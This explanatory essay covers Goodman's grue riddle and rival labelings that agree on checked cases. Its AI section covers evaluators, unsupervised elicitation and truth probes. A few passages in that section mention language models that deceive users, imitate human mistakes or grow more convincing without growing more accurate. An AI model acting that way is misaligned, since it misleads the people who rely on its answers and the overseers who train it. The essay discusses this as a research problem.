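# Goodman's new riddle of induction and rival labelings that agree on every checked case

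## Labels, checking and the items nobody can check

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the mid-twentieth century. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as concluding that the next emerald will be green because every emerald so far has been green. Goodman pointed out that any set of observations fits multiple descriptions, which can disagree about unobserved cases. His best-known example is "grue", a predicate he invented that applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. People who train AI systems now face the same difficulty. They want a system to tell them which statements are true, including statements they cannot check, but the answers they can check fit more than one rule for producing answers.

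### Hume's problem

Goodman's riddle is "new" in contrast to an older one, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1739 in *A Treatise of Human Nature* and shortened in 1748 in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. In the *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether the fact that bread nourished him in the past implies that other bread of the same look and texture will nourish him at another time.

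Hume could find no argument from logic or experience that gets from the first claim to the second. Logic alone is not enough because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. We can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow but tastes of salt. Every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support that assumption is "going in a circle". Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the assumption the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's reasoning as a dilemma in which an argument for the principle must be either demonstrative or probable, and neither kind works.

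Hume accepted that people make such inferences all the time, and he did not advise them to stop. He attributed the inferences to custom. Someone who has often felt heat near a flame comes to expect heat from the next flame, without any reasoning. Custom explains why people have the expectation but leaves open whether it is correct.

Goodman's question remains even if we dismiss Hume's problem and assume that nature is uniform and past patterns continue. The observations so far fit many patterns, which cannot all continue because they lead to conflicting predictions.

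### Counting the labelings that fit

A labeling assigns one of two labels, say "true" or "false", to every item in a set. An item is checked if somebody has reliably established its correct label, and unchecked otherwise. Unchecked items include those that nobody can check. Two labelings are rivals if they agree on every checked item and differ on at least one unchecked item.

Suppose someone has an afternoon to check six arithmetic statements with a pencil. They can easily check the first four (57 is 3 × 19, and 91 is 7 × 13), but not the last two, which concern numbers of more than 150 digits.

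| Statement | Check | Labeling 1 | Labeling 2 | Labeling 3 | Labeling 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 56 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 12 × 12 = 144 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 57 is a prime number | false | false | false | false | false |
| 91 is a prime number | false | false | false | false | false |
| 2^521 − 1 is a prime number | none | true | true | false | false |
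| 2^523 − 1 is a prime number | none | true | false | true | false |

The checks fix four labels. Each of the two remaining statements can take either label, so 2^2 = 4 labelings fit everything the person has established, and any two of them are rivals. In general, if m of n items are checked, 2^(n−m) labelings fit the checks, and only one of them is right on every item.

Here it is Labeling 2. A computer can quickly settle the last two statements, and the first number is prime while the second is not. So whether an item counts as checked depends on who is checking and with what tools.

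Labeling 4 is wrong, but it follows a simple rule: every multiplication is labeled true, and every claim that a number is prime is labeled false. The rule has nothing to do with arithmetic, yet it gets all four checked statements right. Someone who had to work out the meaning of "true" from those four examples alone could easily settle on it. Rivals generated by a short, natural rule are the ones to worry about. A labeling that matches the truth on every checked item and then goes wrong in no particular pattern is just as consistent with the checks, but it is hard to see how anyone would come to adopt it.

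Mathematics offered a much larger example in October 2026. The AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by one of its internal models, which reported progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Here the items are the manuscripts, and the label is whether the proof in each is sound. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Until someone found the error, a labeling that marked all 722 proofs sound and one that marked only those three unsound agreed on every proof a computer had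 checked. Retraction Watch adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, making changes from proof repairs to a corrected citation, and that the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend suspects more errors will turn up.

It is also easy to count an item as checked when the check was of something else. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), quotes a passage from the same Xena post about 290 of OpenAI's theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, and the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. The corollary is a checked item. The conjecture, as far as that code goes, is not. (OpenAI had never presented the code as a proof of every main theorem.)

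### Why this matters for AI

Most of these ideas matter outside philosophy because people ask AI systems questions whose answers they can't look up. Being able to answer such questions is much of what makes a capable system useful.

These systems are mostly language models. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. To turn the model into an assistant, they usually train it further on sample answers that people write, or on people's judgments about which of the model's answers is better. The evaluator is the person or automatic mechanism that does the judging in training.

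An evaluator can only reward answers that look right to the evaluator. Where the evaluator can tell true from false, rewarding convincing answers means rewarding true ones. Elsewhere, a convincing answer can be false, and nobody can detect this from the training data, which consists entirely of the evaluator's verdicts. A system trained this way might learn to report what is true, or it might become a "human simulator", which reports what a person shown the same evidence would believe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on human labels can imitate human mistakes, and that training on human ratings can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

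Researchers have tried two main ways around the unreliable evaluator. One is easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train a model on easy items, whose labels they trust, and hope that it will also answer hard items correctly. In one version that Canavan and colleagues test, the easy items are statements that one number is larger than another, and the hard items are proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. The easy items are the checked ones, and the developers hope that, of all the labelings that fit them, the model will learn the one that is also right about the hard items.

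The other way is to use no correct labels. These label-free methods, also called unsupervised elicitation, start from a guess about a property that the true labels have as a group, and search for labels with that property. *Internal coherence maximization*, for example, looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defines mutual predictability as how well the model can infer each label from all the others. Labels that follow a single concept should predict one another well, and a jumble of labels should not. But that concept could be something other than truth, such as "is a multiplication" in the arithmetic example.

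With no checks, m is zero and the number of possible labelings rises to 2^n, which is 64 for six statements. The method can narrow these down only by using the property it looks for. Many label-free methods also sort statements into two groups without settling which group to call true, so somebody has to decide that separately.

Label-free methods can nevertheless do well. The same work used one to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a counterpart trained on high-quality human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. This impressive result makes it implausible that these methods find only junk. But the comparison was limited to tasks that people could label well, and concluding that the methods also work on tasks nobody can would itself be an induction.

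Experiments in this area use items whose labels the researchers already know. The researchers hide those labels from the method during training, then use them to score it. Canavan and colleagues, for example, use a labeled easy set, an unlabeled hard set and a separate test set with known answers. They note that no such answers would exist for tasks truly beyond human ability. How well the hidden labels substitute for those missing answers depends on whether the experiment contains the kinds of rival labelings that a real task would contain.

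### Activations, probes and inductive bias

The simplest way to get a label from a language model is to give it a statement, ask a question such as "Is this true?", and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". But the model's output may not match the information stored in it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a model may repeat a common misconception or deceive its users. So some methods take the label from the computation that leads up to the answer rather than from the answer itself.

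A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes new lists of numbers from the lists it receives and passes them to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. In their experiments on a model called Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues read the activations at layer 30 of 80.

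A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and outputs a label. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. For example, suppose the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 3 and −2, and the constant is zero. The products are 2, −3 and −1, so the total is −2 and the label is "false". In general, the total is w·φ + b, where φ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Probes often convert this total, z, into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which here gives about 0.12 for "true".

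Training a probe means choosing w and b. A method that uses labeled items adjusts them until the probe's outputs match the labels. A label-free method adjusts them until the outputs have some property that is assumed to indicate truth. Neither method changes the model.

A real list of activations has thousands of entries, so the probe has thousands of weights to adjust. When there are more weights than training items, there is usually some setting of the weights that reproduces any given labeling of those items, and many settings that reproduce the correct one. These settings can give different answers on new items, so a perfect score on the checked items does not determine which probe one has found.

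Inductive bias determines it. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the observed instances. A learner needs bias in this neutral sense, as the table of six statements shows. Two of the four surviving labelings classify 2^521 − 1 as prime and two do not, so a learner relying on the checks alone would have to guess.

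Inductive bias has many sources, and nobody chooses most of them with truth in mind. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the probe that training produces can depend on the wording of the prompt, the optimization algorithm or the choice of model, and no robust argument guarantees that any of these will favor knowledge. Salience (how strongly a feature stands out in the activations) also matters a good deal in practice. A method that favors salient features will find truth only if truth is the most salient feature.

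Inductive bias plays much the same role in machine learning as custom does in Hume's account of induction. It explains why a learner generalizes from the observed cases in one way rather than another, but it is not evidence that this way is right. To judge whether it is right, one has to compare particular rival labelings, identify the items on which they agree and differ, and ask what could decide between them.

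In the arithmetic example, the two rival labelings are the truth and the rule that accepts multiplications and rejects claims of primality. They agree on all four checked statements and, by luck, on 2^523 − 1, but they disagree on 2^521 − 1. A computer could decide between them directly. The person with the pencil could also do so by adding the statement "7 is a prime number" to the list, which is true and easy to check, but which the rule labels false. A slightly different rule, on which small numbers can be prime but very large ones cannot, would pass that test too.

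## Green and grue emeralds: Goodman's argument

Goodman first posed his riddle in a three-page note of 1946, *A Query on Confirmation*, using a rule whose verdict changes just past the last checked item. He was replying to the logicians Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap, Paul Oppenheim and Olaf Helmer. They were trying to define confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, as precisely as logic defines a valid deduction. Hempel called his definition "purely syntactical" because it used only the form of the sentences, but Goodman's examples show that form alone is not enough to define confirmation.

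### Ninety-nine red marbles

Suppose someone drew a marble from a bowl on each of the 99 days up to and including VE Day (Victory in Europe Day, May 8, 1945), and every marble was red. We expect the next one to be red. Goodman then introduces a predicate "S", which applies to red marbles drawn by VE Day and to non-red marbles drawn later. All 99 marbles are S. Under the formal theories, 99 marbles that are S count as evidence in exactly the same way as 99 red marbles, so the evidence strongly confirms that the hundredth marble will be S, and therefore not red.

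Goodman's argument does not depend on the date in the definition. He gets the same result by numbering the marbles, using the numbers only as names, and defining "S" as "red and not marble 100, or not red and marble 100", which involves no date or order.

Hempel and the others could reply that their theories required the basic predicates of a language to be logically independent, so "red" and "S" could not both be basic in one language. Goodman answered that a language with "S" as a basic predicate instead of "red" meets the requirement equally well, and in that language the red marbles still confirm that the next one won't be red.

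Another example in the note, which Hempel constructed after talking with Goodman and W. V. Quine, shows how much a prediction's degree of confirmation depends on how we describe the same evidence. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, we predict that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. If we describe the tosses one at a time, a third of them were red, and the theory of Hempel and Oppenheim gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15%. If we describe them as 32 groups of three, all 32 groups had the predicted pattern, and the degree of confirmation is 1.

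Goodman thought it would be fatal to correct the lower figure, which leaves out the order of the tosses, by putting everything we observed into the evidence. If we describe 96 tosses with no pattern as one group, the theory gives a degree of 1 to the hypothesis that the next 96 will repeat them exactly. And if the evidence includes the date of each toss, nothing can repeat. We have to pick out some patterns and ignore others, and as far as Goodman knew, nobody had stated the criteria by which people do it. He called the predicates that pass these criteria "projectible".

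### Grue and bleen

The emeralds came nine years later, in Goodman's book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Let t be some time in the future. In full, the definitions of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" are:

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

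Here is how they apply to four stones if t is the start of 2030:

| Color of the stone, always | First examined | Green or blue | Grue or bleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 2020 | green | grue |
| green | 2035 | green | bleen |
| blue | 2020 | blue | bleen |
| blue | 2035 | blue | grue |

None of these stones changes color. People often describe a grue emerald as one that is green until t and then turns blue, but that is a misreading, and Goodman corrected it in *Problems and Projects* (1972). A green emerald that someone examined in 2020 is grue, and it will still be green and still be grue in 2035. (Some philosophers do apply "grue" to momentary stages of a thing rather than to the whole thing, which brings color change back in. Goodman remarked that basically the same riddle arises.)

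With this correction, the rival hypothesis that all emeralds are grue implies that the emeralds nobody will dig up before 2030 are already blue. For the hypothesis to be true, miners must, by luck, reach only green emeralds before then, but no emerald has to change color when 2030 begins.

Suppose we have examined a thousand emeralds, all of them green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, gives two arguments from this evidence. One has the premises "Emerald 1 is green" through "Emerald 1,000 is green" and concludes that all emeralds are green. The other replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. Its premises are also true, since each emerald was green and was examined before t. If a generalization gets its support from its instances, each emerald supports both conclusions. But the conclusions conflict, because one implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green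 and the other implies that it will be blue.

The two conclusions are rival labelings that agree on all thousand checked emeralds and disagree on every emerald not checked before t. Speaks suggests that assuming nature to be uniform makes the problem worse. A world in which all emeralds are grue is uniform with respect to grue.

Goodman's argument extends beyond emeralds to the question of which generalizations their instances support. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. But learning that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is, though the two generalizations have the same form. Philosophers call generalizations like the one about copper "lawlike". Grue makes lawlikeness much harder to explain, because "All emeralds are grue" covers all emeralds everywhere, so we can't rule it out for being limited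 to a room or by some other boundary.

### Swapping the definitions

Most people first object to "grue" because its definition mentions a time. Carnap took a similar view in 1947, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*. He proposed that a projectible predicate must be purely qualitative, meaning that its definition refers to no particular time or place. This requirement would allow "green" and exclude "grue".

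Goodman replied by running the definitions backwards. Imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words. To explain our words to them, we would have to say:

- A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody examines it before t and it is grue.

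The table of stones confirms this, since the green stone from 2020 is grue and the green stone from 2035 is bleen. So for these people, "green" mentions a time and looks like a trick. A ban on predicates that mention time rules out "grue" in our language and "green" in theirs, and the ban itself gives no reason to start from one language rather than the other.

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, puts the argument in its general form. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout the definitions of grue and bleen gives the definitions of green and blue. Any formal property of "green" therefore has a counterpart for "grue", and people who speak in terms of grue and bleen can mirror any objection based on such a property. For example, if we object that green stones from 2020 and 2035 are the same color while grue stones from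 those years are not, they can reply that, in their sense of "same", the two grue stones match and the two green stones don't, since one is grue and the other is bleen.

Norton thinks the symmetry achieves less than it seems to. Philosophers knew long before Goodman that a pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman added an apparent proof that no account of induction could ever choose between the continuations, but the proof works only if the symmetry is complete. In ordinary life it isn't, because green stones reflect light of much the same wavelengths whenever anyone examines them, while the wavelengths for grue stones depend on whether someone examined them before t. To restore the symmetry, we would have to redefine wavelength in the same way, then the instruments that measure it, and eventually all of science. Norton argues that we would then have strong reason to think the two sciences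 state the same facts in different notations, leaving nothing to choose between, much as physicists can describe the same motion in two frames of reference.

This is a good reply to the claim that no account of induction could distinguish green from grue. It doesn't save accounts that rely only on the form of the sentences, and Norton agrees that those fail. Someone who appeals to wavelengths is also already projecting "has this wavelength" rather than its grue-like counterpart, and that choice still needs to be justified.

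### What a thousand emeralds do to the odds

We can also state the riddle in terms of probability. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, update them with Bayes' theorem. For two hypotheses and a body of evidence E, it gives

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(all green) / P(all grue)] × [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. On the right, the first ratio is the prior odds, and the second compares how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. Sober points out in *No Model, No Inference* (1994) that if E is "the emeralds examined so far are green", both hypotheses imply E. Each therefore gives E a probability of 1, so the second ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change. If the odds were 99 to 1 in favor of green at the start, they are still 99 to 1 after a thousand green emeralds, and if they started at 1 to 99, they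 stay there.

We still learn something from the emeralds. Suppose we give "all green" a prior probability of 9.9% and "all grue" 0.1%. The other 90% goes to a third hypothesis, on which each emerald is independently green or blue with equal probability. On that hypothesis, the probability of ten green emeralds in a row is only 1/1,024.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After 10 green emeralds | After 1,000 |
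|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 9.9% | 98.1% | 99% |
| All emeralds are grue | 0.1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| Each is green or blue by coin toss | 90% | 0.87% | almost 0 |
| Odds of green to grue | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

The green emeralds nearly rule out the coin-toss hypothesis. Its lost probability is divided between "all green" and "all grue" in proportion to their prior probabilities, so both become about ten times as probable. Sober uses "confirm" to mean raising a hypothesis's probability, and in that sense the evidence confirms "all grue" too, which Goodman had denied.

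An observation can, however, make a generalization more probable without changing the probability of the next case. Sober illustrates this with balls whose colors are independent and equally likely to be red or green. With two such balls, the probability that both are green is 1/4. Once we see that the first is green, it rises to 1/2, but only because half of the generalization has turned out to be true. The probability that the second ball is green stays at 1/2.

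Whether we learn anything about the next emerald depends on the prior. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows this with two emeralds, one examined before t and the other after. Someone with no idea how many are green might consider zero, one and two equally likely. Someone with no idea how many are grue might do the same for grue. The table lists the emeralds' colors in order of examination, with G for green and B for blue.

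| | Equal chances for 0, 1 or 2 green | Equal chances for 0, 1 or 2 grue |
|---|---|---|
| GG | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| GB | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BG | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BB | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that the second is green, if the first is | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both priors give the first emerald an even chance of being green, and both seem to express ignorance about the emeralds' color. But under the prior on the right, observing a green emerald lowers the probability that the next one is green.

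Sober doubts that anyone can justify a prior that favors "all green" without relying on experience. He suggests that we find "all green" more plausible than "all grue" because we hold certain theories, for instance that emeralds share a physical structure and that this structure determines their color. Those theories also go beyond our past observations.

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth tries to do better, starting from the lucky miners. If we examine emeralds in random order and their colors are independent of when we examine them, then any two orderings with the same number of green emeralds are equally probable. "All grue" allows only one ordering, with every green emerald ahead of every blue one. If we will examine ten emeralds, five of them before t, there are 252 ways to order five green and five blue ones, so the prior probability of "all grue" is at most 1/252. With five before t out of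 fifty, it is at most 1/2,118,760. "All green" has no such limit, because ten green emeralds have only one ordering.

The mathematics is right, and the argument explains why "all grue" seems like such a coincidence. It relies mostly on the assumption that color doesn't depend on when we look. A grue speaker could make the same assumption about grue and get the opposite limit. Neth answers that grue can't be independent of the time of examination if we are sampling at random, since one green and one blue emerald could turn up in either order. But he allows in *Gruesome predictions* that a thoroughgoing subjectivist, for whom priors are just personal judgments, will see no objective way to choose between the two assumptions.

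An emerald examined after t would decide between "all green" and "all grue." If it is green, "all grue" is false, whatever prior probability that hypothesis had. But the same emerald also fits another version of grue, with t set a day later.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* relied on how people have used the two words in the past. People project a hypothesis when they adopt it after examining only some of its cases. They have projected hypotheses about green things countless times and hypotheses about grue things hardly ever, so Goodman called "green" much better entrenched than "grue". His symmetry argument concerns the words' definitions, so it doesn't affect this difference in their history.

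Entrenchment belongs to the set of things a word applies to, so a newly coined word for exactly the green things would immediately be as well entrenched as "green", despite being unfamiliar.

The ranking applies only when hypotheses conflict. A hypothesis is a candidate if it has at least one supporting case, no known counterexample, and some unexamined cases. Both emerald hypotheses qualify. They conflict about emeralds first examined after t, and "All emeralds are green" overrides its rival because "green" is better entrenched than "grue". In the final version of the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, a candidate is projectible if better entrenched hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

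The subject of a hypothesis matters as well as its predicate. Goodman coined "emeruby" for emeralds examined before t and rubies not examined before t. Every emeruby observed so far is green, so "All emerubies are green" is a candidate hypothesis, and it implies that rubies first examined after t will be green. "Green" is well entrenched but "emeruby" is not, so "All rubies are red" overrides "All emerubies are green."

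Entrenchment sometimes doesn't settle which hypothesis to project. Let a thing be "grund" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is round. Let "grare" be the same with "square" for "round". Every emerald examined so far is both. "All emeralds are grund" and "All emeralds are grare" agree with "All emeralds are green" about color, but they conflict with each other about shape, and neither new word has much of a record in past predictions. Unless a better entrenched hypothesis about the shapes of emeralds rules them out, both are "nonprojectible" under Goodman's theory, so we should project neither.

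New predicates are a harder case, because scientists constantly need them and they have no record of past projection. Goodman argued that a new predicate can draw on the record of a related one. Suppose we have emptied several bags from a stack of bags of marbles, and each held marbles of a single color, though the color differed from bag to bag. We now draw one red marble from another bag in the stack, B. "Marble in bag B" has never been projected, but it is related to "bagful of marbles in the stack", and our evidence about other bagfuls supports the generalization "Every bagful in the stack is uniform in color". Goodman called this an overhypothesis of "All the marbles in bag B are red", because it generalizes over many such hypotheses. Together with the one red marble, it supports "all red" over the rival hypothesis that the marbles we draw before noon are red and the rest are blue.

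Overhypotheses help explain why scientists sometimes generalize from one or two samples. When chemists first isolated gallium in the 1870s, nobody had projected anything about it, but chemists had already projected that any pure element has a definite melting point at a given pressure. A few careful measurements were therefore enough to conclude that gallium in general melts at about 30 °C.

An overhypothesis also has to pass the test of entrenchment. Otherwise someone could invent a word that applies to bag B and every chessboard, observe that chessboards have two colors, and conclude that bag B probably does too.

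### Habit and new words

The obvious objection is that entrenchment only reflects our habits. If our ancestors had projected "grue", then by Goodman's theory we should now expect blue emeralds. Goodman knew this and replied that we were asking for too much. In his view, we justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they agree with the deductions we accept, correcting each to fit the other. John Rawls later named this process "reflective equilibrium". Goodman thought induction could have only this kind of justification. He also thought entrenchment was what made predicates right, so it was no coincidence that the right ones had become entrenched.

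That position is consistent and fits Goodman's view that Hume's problem was a pseudo-problem. But many people come to the riddle with a different question, which is what color the next emerald will be. The fact that we have said "green" more often is evidence about its color only if the predicates people project are somehow connected to what the world is like. "Grue" would have succeeded as often as "green" so far if anyone had tried it, so arguing that predicates that kept failing would have dropped out of use gives no reason to favor "green".

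Goodman assumes that we know which hypotheses people adopted, but a determined skeptic can question this too. Before t, people have applied "green" only to things examined before t, so the skeptic can ask how we know that they meant green, and not grue, all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links grue to this puzzle about meaning, which Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982.

Critics have also attacked the details of the theory. In the 1960s Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that it did not adequately solve the riddle, and Goodman replied in a note to the 1973 edition of his book. Others have looked for a criterion outside the record, in similarity, simplicity or counterfactual tests.

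Another worry is that entrenchment makes science conservative. Goodman replied that a new word can inherit entrenchment, as "gallium" did, and that it needs none if its hypotheses don't conflict with better-entrenched ones. He also replied that a counterexample rules out even a well-entrenched hypothesis, since entrenchment only ranks hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far.

A difficulty remains when a new idea fits the evidence no better than the old one but turns out to be right. In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, while Einstein's formula gives a larger value, by a proportion that grows with speed. At 300 meters per second the difference is less than one part in a trillion, so no measurement of momentum in 1890 could have distinguished the two formulas. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's figure is about 2.3 times Newton's. Entrenchment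 would have favored Newton's formula until physicists began experimenting with fast electrons in the early twentieth century. Goodman could fairly say that a sound induction may have a false conclusion and that nobody in 1890 had any reason to prefer the other formula, but his criterion would still have picked the wrong formula for fast particles.

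## Rules proposed for preferring green to grue

Goodman looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in the history of the two words. Most philosophers who took up the riddle wanted a difference that would exist even if nobody had ever made a prediction, and they have proposed many. According to Norton, a 1994 anthology on grue includes a 177-page annotated bibliography. No proposal has won general agreement. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) reports that many philosophers now doubt a solution is possible, but he proposes one.

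Each proposal is a projectibility criterion, a rule for deciding which predicate to extend to new cases when several fit the data. It is easy to write a rule that picks green, but hard to write one that a grue speaker could not adopt, word for word, to pick grue.

### Purely qualitative predicates

Carnap required projectible predicates to be purely qualitative, as part of a wider classification of properties. Purely qualitative properties, such as being red, are at the opposite extreme from purely positional ones, such as being marble number 100, which consist only of references to particular things, places or times. Mixed properties, such as grue, combine the two.

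The main objection is Goodman's point that the definitions can be swapped, so that "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Carnap could answer that he was classifying properties, not words, so a grue speaker's vocabulary would not make grue any simpler. But he then needed a way to recognize simple properties without starting from anyone's vocabulary, and Goodman did not believe there was one.

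The rule also bans too much. Kepler stated his laws for the planets of one particular star, yet astronomers successfully extended them to Uranus, which nobody in his time knew was a planet.

Still, Carnap's idea has some merit. Someone in a windowless room with a stone, who doesn't know the date or the stone's history, can tell whether it is green but not whether it is grue. A grue speaker who claimed to be able to tell whether it is grue would be making a claim about eyesight, which the swapped definitions don't support.

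### Natural kinds

In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine proposed that a predicate is projectible if the things it applies to form a kind, meaning a group whose members resemble one another. A green emerald and a blue one can both be grue, but they resemble each other less than two green emeralds do. Green things are therefore better candidates for a kind than grue things.

This rule depends on similarity. Quine thought that people have an innate sense of it, because nobody could learn anything otherwise. In a passage that *Natural kind* quotes, he describes an animal that is rewarded for responding to a red circle and then responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike, no animal could form a habit.

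Quine suggested that natural selection probably explains why our innate sense of similarity fits the world well enough to be useful, in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012). He added that this sense changes as a person grows up, and that science eventually replaces it with its own standards. Biologists, for instance, group whales with cows rather than with sharks.

But natural selection does no more than the history of words to favor green over grue. If t is the start of 2030, an animal with an innate sense of grue would have found as much food so far as one with a sense of green. Quine thought it fair to use science to explain how scientists reason, since philosophy had no firmer place to start, but he did not claim that this justified induction. The grue-sensing animal would also need to detect whether anyone had examined a thing before 2030, and it is hard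 to imagine an organ that could do that. This is a good reason to think no such animal exists, although it relies on what we already believe about organs.

Other philosophers doubt that natural kinds can justify preferring green to grue. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, argues that no class of kinds deserves the name "natural". He sides with Goodman, who spoke of "relevant kinds", because people also sort and generalize about musical works, psychological experiments and types of machinery. Scorzato asks what makes "quark" more natural than a predicate like grue. If the answer is that quarks appear in our best theories, then we can't use naturalness to decide which theories are best. He also points out that a rule about predicates doesn't exclude a bad theory stated in good predicates, such as a crude law followed by a long list of exceptions.

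### The counterfactual condition

In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed that we should not project a predicate from observed things to unobserved ones if we know that the observed things have it only because of some feature that the others lack. Suppose every lobster we have seen was red, but we know that cooks had boiled them all. We don't conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red, because the ones we saw would not have been red if nobody had boiled them.

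For emeralds, the feature is that someone examined them before t. A green emerald from 2020 would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t, so "green" passes. But a green stone that nobody examines before t is bleen, so the emerald would not have been grue, and "grue" fails.

On this account, no predicate is good or bad in itself. "Red" is an ordinary predicate, but it fails when the sample is boiled lobsters. "Grue" would pass in a world where emeralds are blue in the ground and, until time t, the light of a miner's lamp turns them green.

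A grue speaker can insist that we live in something like that world, and that this emerald would have been blue, and therefore still grue, if nobody had examined it before t. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that Jackson can't rule this out without arguing in a circle. Nobody has seen the color of an unexamined emerald. We believe such emeralds are green because the examined ones were, and that is the inference Jackson set out to defend.

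Warren (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Grue*, replies that Goodman's symmetry does not apply to this dispute. Both sides accept that "green" can be defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen", but whether an emerald's color depends on anyone examining it is an empirical question, which we can answer from physics, chemistry and optics. We may use that background knowledge to assess a new predicate, as we would to assess anything else. Warren notes that Roskies was open to this kind of reply and claimed only that Jackson's account needed supplementing.

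I think Warren's argument succeeds if the grue speaker challenges only one predicate. If the challenge extends to optics as well, Warren has to explain how we came to know optics. He says we learned it through a long process of observation, induction, deduction and inference to the best explanation. That process needs its own standard for a good explanation, one that favors ordinary optics over a grue-like version that fits the same experiments.

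Some philosophers do not require us to know that the emerald would have been green. Samir Okasha thinks it is enough that we believe it, so someone with the opposite belief would be equally justified in projecting "grue". For Peter Godfrey-Smith, the claim only has to be true, whether or not we can show it.

Christopher Dorst objected to the condition on different grounds in 2016. On the usual account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible world most similar to ours where A happens. A grue speaker thinks grue things look alike, so for that person, the most similar world in which nobody examined our emerald is one where it is blue.

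Warren answers that anyone who used "similar" so differently would no longer mean what we mean by it, and so would not be disagreeing with us. He also shows that relying on these judgments can lead such a person to a false prediction. Let t be the start of 2020. The person projects "all emeralds are grue", picks up an emerald that nobody examined before 2020, deduces that it is blue, and sees that it is green. This is a real problem because Dorst's grue speaker was supposed to agree with us about all the physical facts and differ only about similarity, but the mistake is revealed only after t.

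### Convex regions

In 1990, the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors described similarity geometrically, treating qualities as points in a space where nearby points are similar. Colors, for example, are points in a space with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. He proposed that a natural property is a convex region of such a space, meaning that the region contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Any shade between two green shades, for instance, is also green.

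To test grue, we need a space with one dimension for color and one for the time when someone first examines the stone. We count light of 500 to 565 nanometers as green and light of 450 to 500 nanometers as blue, and we set t at the start of 2030.

| Stone | Wavelength | First examined | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 530 nm | start of 2028 | yes | yes |
| B | 470 nm | start of 2038 | no | yes |
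| C, on the line from A to B | 506 nm | start of 2032 | yes | no |

Stones A and B are grue, but C lies between them and is bleen, so grue is not convex. Green is convex because it is a band across the space with the same limits at every time.

A grue speaker would draw a different space, with a dimension running from grue to bleen instead of one for color. In that space grue is a single band and green is split in two. So convexity favors green only if something settles which dimensions to use. Gärdenfors could appeal to human perception, from which he took the color dimensions, but this brings back the questions about Quine's innate similarity. Scorzato adds that science relies on many quantities that nobody can perceive or measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and that for these the choice of space is too arbitrary for convexity to be very informative.

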